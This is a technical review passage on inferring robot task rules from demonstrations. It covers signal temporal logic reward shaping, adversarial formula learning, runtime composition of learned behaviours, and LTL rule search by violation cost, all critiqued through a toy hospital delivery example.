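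Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, built a method on this idea. The user writes several STL rules and divides them into hard rules, which the robot must never break, and soft rules, such as finishing quickly. The user also draws a graph with arrows from each rule to the rules that depend on it. With n rules, each rule gets the weight

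n − (number of rules that come before it in the graph).

A softmax function then takes the exponential of each weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a hospital robot must stay half a metre away from people (a hard rule), reach the ward, and arrive within five minutes. If each rule depends on those before it, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Three people steer the robot to the ward, none of them perfectly. The table gives the robustness of each run, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 so that metres and minutes can be added together. (The numbers are illustrative.)

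| Demonstration | Distance from people | Reaches ward | On time | Weighted score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but late | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.36 | 3 (best) |
| Stops one room short | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Fast, but brushes a visitor | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.20 | 1 |

The method then turns these scores into rewards for specific locations. If a demonstration keeps the hard rules, every location along it receives a share of the score, with larger shares towards the end to draw the robot along the route. If it breaks a hard rule, only the locations where it did so receive the score, because the rest of the route may be fine. The method multiplies each demonstration's rewards by that demonstration's rank and adds the results. The reward for the ward from the careful run is therefore 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, and the reward for the spot beside the visitor from the fast run is −0.20.

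Finally, the robot trains on this reward with Q-learning. After each move, the program adds the robustness of the run so far on the hard rules to the reward, and ends the attempt if the robot has broken one of those rules. Puranic and colleagues compare this addition to potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because their algorithm adds the robustness itself rather than the change in it.

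The weights do not make a hard rule absolute either. If the fast run had come only slightly too close to the visitor, with a robustness of −0.05, its total score would have been 0.17, and the algorithm would have given a positive reward to the spot where the breach occurred. A bad demonstration receives negative rewards only if the breach is large enough to outweigh the other scores, although Puranic and colleagues state that bad demonstrations always do. In their grid worlds, a robot that steps onto an obstacle misses the required distance by a whole cell, which is enough. In a hospital, the checks during training would have to correct the mistaken reward.

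They tested the method on small grids with obstacles, on FrozenLake (a grid with holes in the ice) and on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to reach a flag on a hill. They compared it with maximum causal entropy IRL, a standard form of IRL that uses no rules.

| Task | Demonstrations for IRL | Demonstrations with STL rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 |
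| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 150 | 4 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

All the demonstrations for IRL were optimal, while the STL method also learned from flawed ones. On a grid with two goals, IRL failed to learn a usable reward even from 300 demonstrations. But the STL rules already identified the goal and the obstacles, which IRL had to work out from its demonstrations. The table therefore shows that a few lines of correct rules can replace dozens or hundreds of demonstrations on small problems. It doesn't show how much the STL method's three or five demonstrations contributed, because the comparison didn't include a learner with the same rules but no demonstrations.

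### Inferring which rules matter most

Ordering many rules by hand becomes impractical. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, infer the graph from the demonstrations. For each demonstration, their algorithm, PeGLearn, draws an arrow from every higher-scoring rule to every lower-scoring one and labels it with the difference in score. It then averages these differences over all demonstrations. If two rules have arrows in both directions, it subtracts the smaller value from the larger and keeps only the arrow that had the larger value.

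Suppose one demonstrator scores 0.8 on punctuality and 0.1 on distance from people, and another scores 0.2 and 0.4. The first demonstrator's scores give an arrow of 0.7 from punctuality to distance, and the second's give an arrow of 0.2 from distance to punctuality. Averaging over the two demonstrators halves the arrows to 0.35 and 0.1, and subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves an arrow of 0.25 from punctuality to distance. Punctuality therefore ranks first, with a softmax weight of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for distance.

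This conclusion is odd, because both demonstrators kept their distance. The algorithm treats a wide margin as a sign of priority, but it may only show that the rule was easy to satisfy. In a narrow corridor, even a careful nurse would pass people with little room to spare. Puranic and colleagues assume that the scores reflect what the demonstrators intended, and report a user study in simulated driving in which the learned orderings matched those of the participants. That supports the assumption for driving, but it would need checking wherever a safety rule can be satisfied only by a small margin.

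### Improving on the demonstrators

Both methods fix the reward before training starts. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, added a loop, so that the robot can learn from its own best runs:

1. Put the demonstrations in a store of best runs.
2. Infer the rule graph and a reward from the store.
3. Train a policy on that reward and record some new runs.
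4. If the new runs score better, update the store and go back to step 2.

The score, called the performance-graph advantage, is the sum of a run's robustness values minus λ times the sum of the differences between every pair of them. The subtraction favours runs whose values are close together. For example, the values (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both add up to 4, but their differences add up to 6 and 2. With λ = 0.3, the runs score 2.2 and 3.4.

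If λ, the weight on differences between a run's rule values, is too large, a run that breaks every rule equally can score higher than one that satisfies some of them. In an example from the paper, one run violates all three rules, with values (−1, −1, −1), and another satisfies one of them, with (−1, 2, −1). Puranic and colleagues point out that differences alone would favour the first run, and they include the sum of the values to prevent this. But with λ = 0.9, a value they use elsewhere, the first run still scores higher, at −3 against −5.4. The second run scores higher only if λ is below 0.5. The robot-arm tasks for which they list λ had only two rules each, and with two rules any λ below 1 avoids this problem.

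The robot-arm tasks were reaching a target position, moving a surgical instrument to a needle, placing a cube and opening a door. The published version of *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* replaces the two reaching tasks with driving to a goal among hazards and closing a cabinet drawer with an arm on a mobile base. All the tasks were simulated, and each used five demonstrations.

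| Task | Failed demonstrations among the five | Demonstrations used by rival methods | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | not reported | 50 | over 99% |
| Reach a needle | not reported | 100 | over 99% |
| Place a cube | 1 | 4 to 100 | 96% |
| Open a door | 2 | 4 to 100 | 100% |
| Drive among hazards | not reported | about 25 | 98% |
| Close a drawer | 1 | no comparison | 100% |

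Puranic and colleagues' summary of the cube and door tasks uses the upper figure of 16 demonstrations for one rival, OPIRL. But OPIRL, the rival that needed the fewest demonstrations, also succeeded with 4, one fewer than the STL method used, though its training was less stable. The success rates for driving and for the drawer measure only whether the robot achieved the goal. Costs for entering unsafe areas averaged 28% and 19%, about the same as for policies trained on expert-written rewards, even though one of the rules was to avoid those costs at all times.

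The origin of the demonstrations matters more. Puranic and colleagues generated them by training a robot on a detailed reward written by experts and recording what it did. The experiments show that five recordings and a few rules can replace such a reward when the recordings come from a robot trained on that reward. They don't show whether five attempts by a nurse with a joystick would work as well.

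In the cube task, the rules required only that the cube reach the right place in time. The robot learned to pick up the cube when the target was in the air and to push it when the target was on the table. Puranic and colleagues count this as a success, and I agree in the case of a cube. But the same rules would also allow a robot to push an open cup of medicine across a table, which could spill it.

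### Learning the rule and the controller together

Sometimes there are demonstrations but no written rule. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) learn an STL formula and a controller at the same time. They borrow from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from real examples.

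Here the network that judges the trajectories is built to be readable as an STL formula. It is trained to find a formula that the expert's trajectories satisfy and the others violate. The controller then learns to satisfy that formula as robustly as possible. The program adds the controller's trajectories to the data as bad examples, so the formula has to become more precise, and the controller trains again. The process stops when no formula can completely separate the controller's trajectories from the expert's. Generating bad examples this way is useful because nobody can record every way of doing a task badly.

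In the first test, a simulated robot learned from 300 demonstrations. The demonstrators went to region A or region B and then to region C, and always avoided an obstacle. After four rounds the formula was

(F[2,14](d_A < 1.5) ∨ F[4,12](d_B < 0.86)) ∧ F[12,20](d_C < 0.69),

where d_A, d_B and d_C are the distances to the centres of the regions. The controller completed the task, but the obstacle is missing from the formula. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula could separate the data without it, and that their method prefers short formulas. The order is also only partly there. Because the time windows for A and C overlap, a robot could reach C at step 12 and A at step 14 and still satisfy the formula. A reader who knew only the formula would not learn that the demonstrators avoided anything, and if someone retrained the controller in a room with the obstacle elsewhere, nothing in the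 rule would keep the robot away from it.

In the second test, the robot's car approached a crosswalk in fog. It couldn't see whether anyone was crossing, so it had to judge from the behaviour of a car in the next lane. Liu and colleagues used 800 simulated trajectories, half good and half bad. The learned formula roughly requires the robot's car to stay above a speed of 1.31 if the other car keeps moving, and to stop at some point between steps 20 and 57 if the other car slows down. In both cases, it must keep its speed below 5.55 between steps 24 and 46. The competition between the networks produced this last limit after an early version of the controller drove too fast and stopped far ahead of the other car.

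This formula is easy to read, and Liu and colleagues say it explicitly reflects the rules the car should obey. But it contains only speeds and times, so a car that stopped just past the crosswalk would satisfy it. In the simulator, the controller did stop in the right place, though the formula does not require it to.

### Composing learned behaviours at deployment

The methods described so far need the rule, or the data to infer it, before training. Another approach trains on demonstrations first and supplies the rule only when the robot starts work. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) motivate this approach in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* by counting possible instructions. With M behaviours, there are M^K possible instructions to perform K of them in order, if behaviours may repeat. Ten behaviours in sequences of four make 10,000 instructions,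 and a method that trains on pairs of instructions and demonstrations would need at least that many pairs to cover them all directly. Such a method may need fewer in practice, because it may generalise to instructions it has never seen, but full coverage quickly becomes impractical as M and K grow.

Zoellner and colleagues train two components on the same demonstrations, and neither receives a formula. The first is a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into short sequences of plausible actions. The second predicts which atomic propositions will be true the next time any of them changes. This requires labels on every demonstration showing when, for example, the light was on or the drawer was open.

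At deployment, the program translates the rule into an automaton and gives each automaton state a value of γ^d, where d is the number of transitions to the nearest accepting state. States from which the robot can no longer satisfy the rule get zero. For the hospital rule with γ = 0.9, *delivered* has value 1, *disinfected* 0.9, *start* 0.81 and *violated* 0. From *start*, suppose the policy generates one action sequence towards the dispenser and another towards the ward. If the predictor gives the first a 90% chance of leading to *disinfected* and otherwise no change, its score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.89. If the second has a 90% chance of leading to *violated* and otherwise no change, its score is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.08. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score and updates the automaton, and the policy then generates new sequences.

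If "the light is on" is simply true or false, a robot that narrowly misses the switch gets the same robustness as one that moves away from it. The predictor helps distinguish the two because it has learned from demonstrations that reaching towards the switch tends to precede the light coming on.

In a flat navigation world, Zoellner and colleagues trained a robot on 10,000 demonstrations of going to a single coloured region. The robot then satisfied every instruction they tried in all 50 runs, including sequences of up to five regions and a patrol of all four, which they judged after two complete rounds. On the three most complicated instructions, DOPPLER, an earlier method that also joins short segments, succeeded in 12% to 60% of runs, and two other methods never succeeded.

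A harder test used CALVIN, a simulated arm that operates a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. After learning from six hours of recordings of people playing with these objects, the robot satisfied six composite instructions in 94.3% of runs on average. Two of the rival methods always predicted trajectories in which the light went off or the drawer closed as requested, but the accompanying actions often failed to produce that result. A real arm trained on 130 demonstrations of pouring crackers into bowls alternated between two bowls for three full cycles in all five runs.

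The method did badly on safety rules introduced only at deployment, such as avoiding a given region while turning off the switch. On average, the robot completed the task and kept the safety rule in only 14% of runs. An optional step that adjusts the chosen actions to increase their robustness raised this to 92.7%. The lowest of the three results with this step was 82%, for keeping the gripper at a set angle while moving the door.

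Zoellner and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee that the robot will satisfy a rule, because it looks only one outcome ahead. In the earlier zone test, entering a purple zone removes all the green ones. A robot told to visit both colours might still go to purple first, because the method would count either colour as equal progress. The predictor also treats propositions as independent. If it gives *ward* and *deliver* a 50% chance each, the program assigns a 25% chance to delivering the medicine without entering the ward, which is impossible in the toy hospital. The robot can also follow only rules about propositions that somebody chose and labelled before training.

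### When the rule is wrong or the demonstrations disagree

The 2023 method's guarantee of improvement assumes that the rules accurately represent the task and that at least one demonstration satisfies all of them. Suppose a hard rule requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from patients, but they can reach the tray only when the robot is within 40 centimetres, so every nurse steers it that close. The method marks every demonstration as bad and penalises the place where the handover happens. The 2021 method, which stops a training attempt as soon as the robot breaks a hard rule, would also end each attempt just before the robot could succeed. Neither method can use the nurses' agreement as evidence that the rule is wrong.

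More recent work goes further and changes the demonstrations to fit the rule. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, 2026) uses a model of the system to correct the parts of a demonstration that violate the specification, then trains on the repaired version. This makes sense when demonstrators make mistakes, and it saves recordings that would otherwise be of little use. But with the half-metre rule, the repair would move every handover out of the patient's reach.

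A rule can also be wrong because it leaves something out. If nurses always steer around a patch of floor that is often wet, and no rule mentions it, the 2021 method preserves some of this habit because it attaches rewards to the places the demonstrators visited. The 2023 method is more likely to lose the habit. In most of its experiments, the robot's own runs replaced all the stored demonstrations after a training cycle, so later rewards came from runs that nobody had selected for avoiding the wet floor.

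Liu and colleagues fit the formula to the demonstrations, so the two seldom conflict at first, but a person can introduce a conflict later. They added a speed limit of 10 to the learned crosswalk formula, lowered it to 4 to represent roadworks, and retrained the controller, which kept to the new limit although the demonstrators had driven faster. A limit of 1 would have contradicted the learned requirement to stay above 1.31 while the other car keeps moving. A controller that maximises robustness would then settle at about 1.16, halfway between the two, and break both rules. The robustness would be negative, so a designer who checked it would notice the conflict.

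In Zoellner and colleagues' method, the demonstrations limit what any rule can achieve, because the robot chooses only among actions that its policy proposes. If the rule requires something nobody demonstrated, or if every proposed action would break it, the robot still picks the one with the highest score. A robot used near patients would need a minimum score below which it stops and calls someone.

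## How can a robot infer the rule from what it sees a demonstrator do?

As the toy hospital showed, a single demonstration can satisfy several different rules. It also satisfies G ⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. At the other extreme, it satisfies a long formula listing every step the demonstrator took. A useful rule is stricter than G ⊤ but less strict than the long formula.

Kasenberg and Scheutz treated inferring the rule as an optimisation problem in 2017. Their learner receives a few demonstrations, the labelling function and the full MDP, including its transition probabilities. It searches for short LTL formulas that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour does. Programmers had already extracted temporal-logic rules from records of software, but those programs were deterministic, whereas a demonstrator in an MDP can try to follow a rule and fail by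 chance.

They were responding to the two complaints about IRL, that rewards are hard to explain and may not capture temporal goals. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the first with two carers. One calls a nurse for somebody in pain, and the other rushes over to hold the person's hand. The carers act differently but follow the same norm, which would not be clear from numbers attached to states.

### Violation cost

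The simplest test of a formula is whether a run satisfies it, but this treats a run with one bad state and a run with nothing but bad states as equal failures of "always good". Kasenberg and Scheutz instead ask how many time steps someone would have to delete from the run to make it satisfy the formula. A step at time t counts as γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, so the total stays finite even for an endless run. The violation cost of a run τ under a formula φ is

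Viol(τ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t,

where the minimum is over all sets of deleted steps that leave a run satisfying φ. A run that already satisfies φ costs nothing.

Take the rule G good and an illustrative discount of 0.9.

| Run | Steps to delete | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven bad states | all eleven | 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁰ = 6.9 |
| One bad, one good, nine bad | all except the second | 6.9 − 0.9 = 6.0 |

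Suppose the hospital robot goes from the corridor into the ward, comes out, disinfects, and then returns to the ward to deliver. Deleting the first ward visit is enough to make the run satisfy the hospital rule, so the run's penalty is 0.9.

That figure depends on when the breach happened and how long it lasted. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, explicitly assume that a long violation is worse than a short one. An infection-control team might disagree, because one undisinfected step beside a vulnerable patient can do more harm than an hour in an empty ward. The discount also gives earlier breaches a larger penalty, so the same visit at time 20 would add only 0.12, although the patient would be no safer.

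### Keeping or suspending each step

There are 2,048 ways to choose which of eleven steps to delete, and each further step doubles that number. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid checking them all by adding a second choice to the product MDP, which tracks the robot's state and the automaton's state together. After each new state, the program either keeps the step and updates the automaton as usual, or suspends the step, which leaves the automaton's state unchanged and adds a discounted penalty of 1.

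In the hospital run, keeping the early visit would move the automaton to *violated*, and no later step could undo this. Suspending the visit leaves the automaton in *start*, and the program can then keep all the remaining steps. To find the sequence of choices with the lowest total penalty, the program works through the run one step at a time and records the lowest penalty for reaching each automaton state.

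The program could avoid every cost by keeping all the steps and letting the automaton fail. To discourage this, Kasenberg and Scheutz give each hopeless state the largest possible cost, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this example. But the update they use to calculate a policy's cost discounts this penalty to 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the robot moves into a hopeless state at the next step. Suspending every step costs 10, so the update can underestimate the cost of a rule that the robot breaks almost all the time.

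Another difficulty is that demonstrations end, whereas LTL describes infinite runs. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts at random after the recording stops. They admit this is probably false, but assuming continued obedience would make every candidate rule look better than the recording justifies. The expected cost of the random continuation, called the tail term, matters a great deal.

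### What happened, and what the demonstrator was trying to do

Kasenberg and Scheutz define two ways of scoring a formula. The state-based objective uses only the states that the demonstrator visited. For m demonstrations it is

(sum of the demonstrations' violation costs) − m × (expected cost of random behaviour).

Lower scores are better. G ⊤ scores zero, because neither the demonstrator nor a random robot can violate it.

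Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this in SlimChance, a world with a good state, a bad state and two actions, trying and not trying. Trying leads to the good state 1% of the time and otherwise to the bad one, and not trying always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator's rule was G good, so it tried at every step. They recorded three demonstrations of ten steps. Two consisted of eleven bad states, and the third reached the good state once, on the first attempt. The table above shows both kinds of run.

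A robot acting at random tries half the time, so it has a 0.5% chance of reaching the good state at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected violation cost from the start is 9.96.

| Demonstration | Recorded steps | Tail term | Total | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third (no good state) | 6.86 | 3.12 | 9.98 | +0.03 |
| Second (one good state) | 5.96 | 3.12 | 9.08 | −0.87 |

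The three differences add up to −0.81, almost entirely because of one lucky step. In 74% of such experiments, none of the thirty attempts would succeed. The true rule would then score +0.09, meaning that a demonstrator who tried as hard as possible would look slightly less obedient than a robot acting at random. That score is worse than the zero for G ⊥, the impossible rule that something false must always hold.

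The action-based objective scores a rule using the actions the demonstrator chose. For each state of the product MDP that appears in the demonstrations, the program records which actions the demonstrator took there. It then models a robot that picks at random among those actions, or among all available actions in states the demonstrations never reached. The score is this robot's expected violation cost minus that of a fully random robot. In SlimChance, the modelled robot always tries, so it reaches the good state twice as often as the random one. With a discount of 0.9, the true rule scores −0.045, a small advantage that would be almost the same if every attempt in the recordings had failed.

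The distinction between states and actions also matters in the toy hospital, because the floor slopes. A robot may head for the dispenser but roll into the ward. Its states then break the rule, even though its action was an attempt to follow it.

The action-based objective handles bad luck better than mistakes. The program records only whether the demonstrator ever took an action in a given state, not how often. If a nurse turns towards the dispenser 99 times and towards the ward once by mistake, the imagined robot makes each turn half the time. More demonstrations give her more chances to make a mistake, so they could make her look less careful.

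### What the search found in SlimChance

Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming, which imitates natural selection, to search for formulas. The program represents each formula as a tree of symbols. It starts with 100 formulas. In each of 50 generations, it favours those that score well, swaps branches between them and makes random changes. A formula's complexity is the number of symbols in its tree, so G good has a complexity of 2.

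The program scores explanation and brevity separately and returns the Pareto-efficient formulas, meaning those for which it found no alternative that did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran each search 20 times and reported the formulas that were efficient in at least two runs. They considered only formulas that begin with "always", so the search could not have returned the original hospital rule, which concerns only the first disinfection and delivery.

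In SlimChance, the state-based search listed the true rule, G good, in 2 of the 20 runs and returned the impossible rule G ⊥ in the other 18. The action-based search listed the true rule in all 20.

The contrast supports using actions, but the state-based scores are puzzling. Under the definition, the true rule should score better than the impossible one at any discount, because the second demonstration contains a good state. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead report −0.3139852 for both. They do not report the discount, but this number equals −3 × (1 − 0.99¹¹) to seven decimal places, which suggests a discount of 0.99 and a calculation that gave the second demonstration no credit for its good state. The 18 failures may therefore come partly from the program rather than the objective. The objective would still have the same weakness in the 74% of cases where no attempt succeeds.

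The action-based method found the true rule in all 20 runs only in the sense that the rule was on the list each time. It was the shortest formula there, but others explained the behaviour better. G(good ∨ X good), which forbids two bad states in a row, scored −0.94, while the true rule scored −0.46 (lower is better). The longer formula scores about twice as well because every good state lets the program keep one bad state next to it, which saves two deletions instead of one. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the choice to the designer, and a designer who cared more about explanatory power than brevity would have picked the wrong rule.

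Two of the other formulas on the list, G((X good) U good) and G((X good) ∨ good), mean the same as G(good ∨ X good). The search compares symbols and scores, so it lists the three as separate rules, and a reader would have to work out that they are equivalent.

### What the search found in CleaningWorld

CleaningWorld has 77 states and involves a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery. Vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of charge. The robot can also dock, wait on the charger and undock, and if its battery runs out it can do nothing more. The intended rule was

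G((X vacuum) U roomClean),

which requires the robot to vacuum at every step until the room is clean.

The room started with five units of dirt and the robot with three units of charge. The robot vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more and recharged again, which took all ten recorded steps. CleaningWorld has no randomness, so all three demonstrations were identical and the learner effectively had only one example to learn from.

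| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs that listed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean: the room is always clean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | all 20 |
| G(F roomClean): the room is clean again and again | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | all 20 |
| G((X vacuum) U roomClean): the intended rule | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | none |

Both searches generated the intended formula, but neither reported it among the best, because G(F roomClean) is shorter and scores slightly better, by 0.5% under the state-based objective and by less than 0.1% under the action-based one.

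The good state-based score for G roomClean is more surprising, because the demonstrator broke this rule at every observed step. The recording stops with one unit of dirt still on the floor, so the room is dirty in all eleven states. No robot could do worse over those steps, so the good score must come entirely from the tail term. The demonstrator left a nearly clean room and a charged battery, and a robot acting at random has a fair chance of finishing the job from there. A robot acting at random from the beginning has much more dirt to clear and is more likely to run out of charge.

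The demonstrator often broke the intended rule as well. Six of its ten actions were docking, waiting or undocking rather than vacuuming. It could not have vacuumed at every step, because the battery would have died with two units of dirt left.

### Is a simpler rule a failure or a success?

Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the simpler formulas, particularly G roomClean, arguably describe the behaviour better than the intended formula, since they are shorter and generate identical trajectories. This argument has some merit, because most people who tell a robot to keep vacuuming until the room is clean want a clean room, and a formula that states the purpose may be more useful than one that states the method.

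The claim about identical trajectories is doubtful for G(F roomClean). A robot can sit on its charger for a week, clean afterwards, and still satisfy that formula with a violation cost of zero, so the formula doesn't favour a robot that starts at once. G roomClean does penalise delay, because every time step when the room is dirty adds to the cost.

The formulas also differ once the robot has other equipment, such as a broom. G roomClean allows sweeping, while the intended rule requires vacuuming. G roomClean omits a requirement that protected patients if the hospital chose vacuuming because sweeping throws dust into the air, but it is an improvement if vacuuming was just the only method available. The demonstrations can't show which reason applies, because the demonstrator had no broom.

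So the search found a formula that summarises what the robot achieved, but it did not recover the rule that produced the behaviour. That failure matters more to somebody deciding whether to trust the robot, because they would read the formula to predict what the robot will do in situations nobody has recorded.

Both experiments also made the learner's task easier than it would be with people, because the demonstrators were programs that minimised violation cost, the same quantity the learner used to judge them. A nurse doesn't choose her route that way, so neither experiment shows how well the method would work with her demonstrations.

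### Running time and known dynamics

Kasenberg and Scheutz call scalability the method's major drawback. Each action-based run took about six minutes in SlimChance and about nine hours in CleaningWorld, and the state-based runs took roughly half as long. The computer has to recalculate how much random behaviour would violate each candidate formula, and each pass of that calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of states. With ten times as many states, and everything else equal, a nine-hour run would take more than five weeks. The number of possible formulas also grows exponentially with their length, so the search is more likely to find simple rules that explain the behaviour fairly well than complicated ones that explain it better.

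In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) considered this the closest work to their own, but objected that it was slow to run even with two states and two actions. Their alternative avoids much of this calculation, but Kasenberg and colleagues point out that it works only for rules whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, which excludes endless requirements such as G(F roomClean).

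The method also assumes that the learner knows every transition probability, that it can observe the full state, and that nobody else is acting in the environment, none of which is true in a hospital corridor. These results are from 2017, and later work has removed some of the restrictions. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) also evolves formulas as trees and penalises long ones, but its robot learns by trial and error, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. It compares the demonstrations with policies the robot has already learned instead of with random behaviour. This is a harder test, because a formula has to rule out competent ways of doing the task that the demonstrator avoided.

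### Would a reward have worked as well?

Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could express the goal in both of their examples. It could reward being in the good state in SlimChance and having a clean room in CleaningWorld. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could probably recover these rewards faster than their search found its formulas. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but not that it can capture temporal goals that rewards miss. They also don't show whether formulas explain behaviour better than rewards do, because nobody was asked to read the formulas.

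Kasenberg and colleagues tried to provide the missing comparison in 2018. They simulated a robot that cares for a patient. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot should provide care exactly when the patient's latest signal was consent. In 500 trials, they gave a standard IRL program 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In every trial, the policy it learned chose wrongly 30% to 70% of the time. They concluded that IRL failed because the state doesn't record the patient's current preference.

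However, the state records whether the robot provided care at the previous step. Once the patient has given a first signal, the robot can therefore always act correctly by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. This policy depends only on the current state, so the robot could learn it from a reward for the correct action in each state.

The IRL program could not learn such a reward, because it assigned rewards only to states, not to actions. In this simulation, the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance. A reward for states alone therefore ranks the two actions the same way in every state, so the best policy is to provide care always or never. Either is wrong about half the time, which fits the reported range. The experiment shows only the limits of rewards that depend on the state alone. The three-state example from Arnold and colleagues is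 stronger, because its state contains no such substitute for memory.

The comparison was also incomplete because Kasenberg and colleagues did not run their own method on the consent task. They say it could find the rule in principle but would take a long time because the rule is complicated. They did test it on demonstrators that had no rule and were maximising random rewards on a 4 × 4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the inferred formula earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the demonstrator was following a rule.

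They argue that a designer who knew which part of the missing history to add to the state would practically know the norm already. This is their reply to the familiar objection that a designer could add that history, and it is a better argument for inferring rules than the experiment is. But somebody still has to supply the propositions, because a formula can't include the patient's signals unless somebody has labelled them.

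More recent work weakens the contrast between rules and rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer a whole reward machine from states and the demonstrator's policy, without seeing rewards or labels. They show the method working only on small grid worlds, but it learns for itself what to remember, which Arnold and colleagues had said inverse reinforcement learning alone could not do.

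Their learner can also ask for longer versions of particular trajectories when the data are ambiguous. Kasenberg and Scheutz had suggested a similar method for formulas, in which the learner could invent a new environment and ask the demonstrator to act in it. In CleaningWorld, it could add a broom to the room. If the demonstrator swept, that would show that the rule didn't require vacuuming. If the demonstrator kept vacuuming even though sweeping was quicker, the learner would have a reason to prefer the longer formula.

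## How do other methods infer rules, and can demonstrations single out the right one?

In the toy hospital, the dispenser is one step from the corridor, and a robot that enters the ward stays there, so the robot either reaches the dispenser at its first step or never does. Every possible run that satisfies F disinfect therefore also satisfies X disinfect, and no number of demonstrations in that building can show which rule the demonstrator has in mind. The difference appears only in a building where the dispenser is two steps away, because a robot there can still satisfy F disinfect but cannot satisfy X disinfect.

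Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the designer to choose from a list of candidate rules. Other researchers rank the candidates by probability or use assumptions about the demonstrator to exclude some. Most of these methods date from 2018 to 2022. Work from 2025 and 2026 handles faulty recordings and changing surroundings, and lets the learner ask questions.

### What successful demonstrations leave open

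A learner that sees only successes can always explain them with G ⊤, the rule that permits everything. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, connect this problem to Gold's 1967 proof that no method can be sure of eventually identifying an arbitrary finite automaton from positive examples alone. The same holds for LTL formulas over finite runs. A later demonstration may violate a guess that is too strict and so expose the mistake, but every later demonstration will satisfy a guess that is too permissive.

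One remedy is to prefer the tightest rule, the one that permits as little as possible. On its own, this preference produces a rule that permits only the demonstrations, so Roy and colleagues also limit the rule's size. For automata, their program starts with one that accepts every run. It then uses a solver to find an automaton within the size limit that accepts every demonstration, accepts no run that the previous automaton rejected, and rejects at least one that it accepted. The program repeats this step until no such automaton exists. Several automata can meet this stopping condition, and the program returns only one of them.

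A learner that prefers tight rules avoids rules that are too permissive, but it may choose one that is too strict. For example, X disinfect (disinfect at the next step) is as short as F disinfect (disinfect eventually) and permits fewer runs, so the learner will choose it if every demonstrator starts next to the dispenser. A demonstration from a larger building, where the dispenser is more than one step away, would expose the error.

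An example of bad behaviour also helps. Labelling the run "corridor, ward" as unacceptable excludes both G ⊤ and F deliver. But Roy and colleagues point out that collecting such examples could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians, so most of the methods below use a substitute.

### Bayesian inference over templates

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), limit the candidates with templates. Every candidate rule joins clauses of three kinds:

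- G p: the condition p must always hold.
- F w: the robot must complete subtask w.
- ¬w₂ U w₁: the robot must not complete w₂ until it has completed w₁.

The last two kinds can include a condition that makes them apply only when the subtask is required. The hospital rule fits these templates, since ¬ward U disinfect is an ordering clause and F deliver is a completion clause. The repaired rule, which makes the robot disinfect again after each visit, doesn't fit, so the method can't return it.

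The designer supplies the propositions, the labelling function and the list of possible subtasks, and the learner decides which clauses belong in the rule. Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner gives each candidate rule a prior probability. Shah and colleagues tried three priors for the ordering clauses. The first allows only one fixed sequence of all the subtasks. The second allows several separate sequences, and the third allows branching, where one subtask must come before several others that can be done in any order.

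Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the demonstrations would be if the candidate were true. Shah and colleagues don't assume any knowledge of how the robot moves, so they use a rough substitute for the likelihood. N clauses can be true or false in 2^N combinations, which they treat as equally probable, and a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula counts in proportion to 2^N. Adding a clause that every demonstration satisfies doubles the formula's relative likelihood with each demonstration. After ten demonstrations, its likelihood is 1,024 times that of the formula without the clause. A demonstration that violates the formula lowers its likelihood, and Shah and colleagues set this penalty so that one violation would cancel four satisfying demonstrations.

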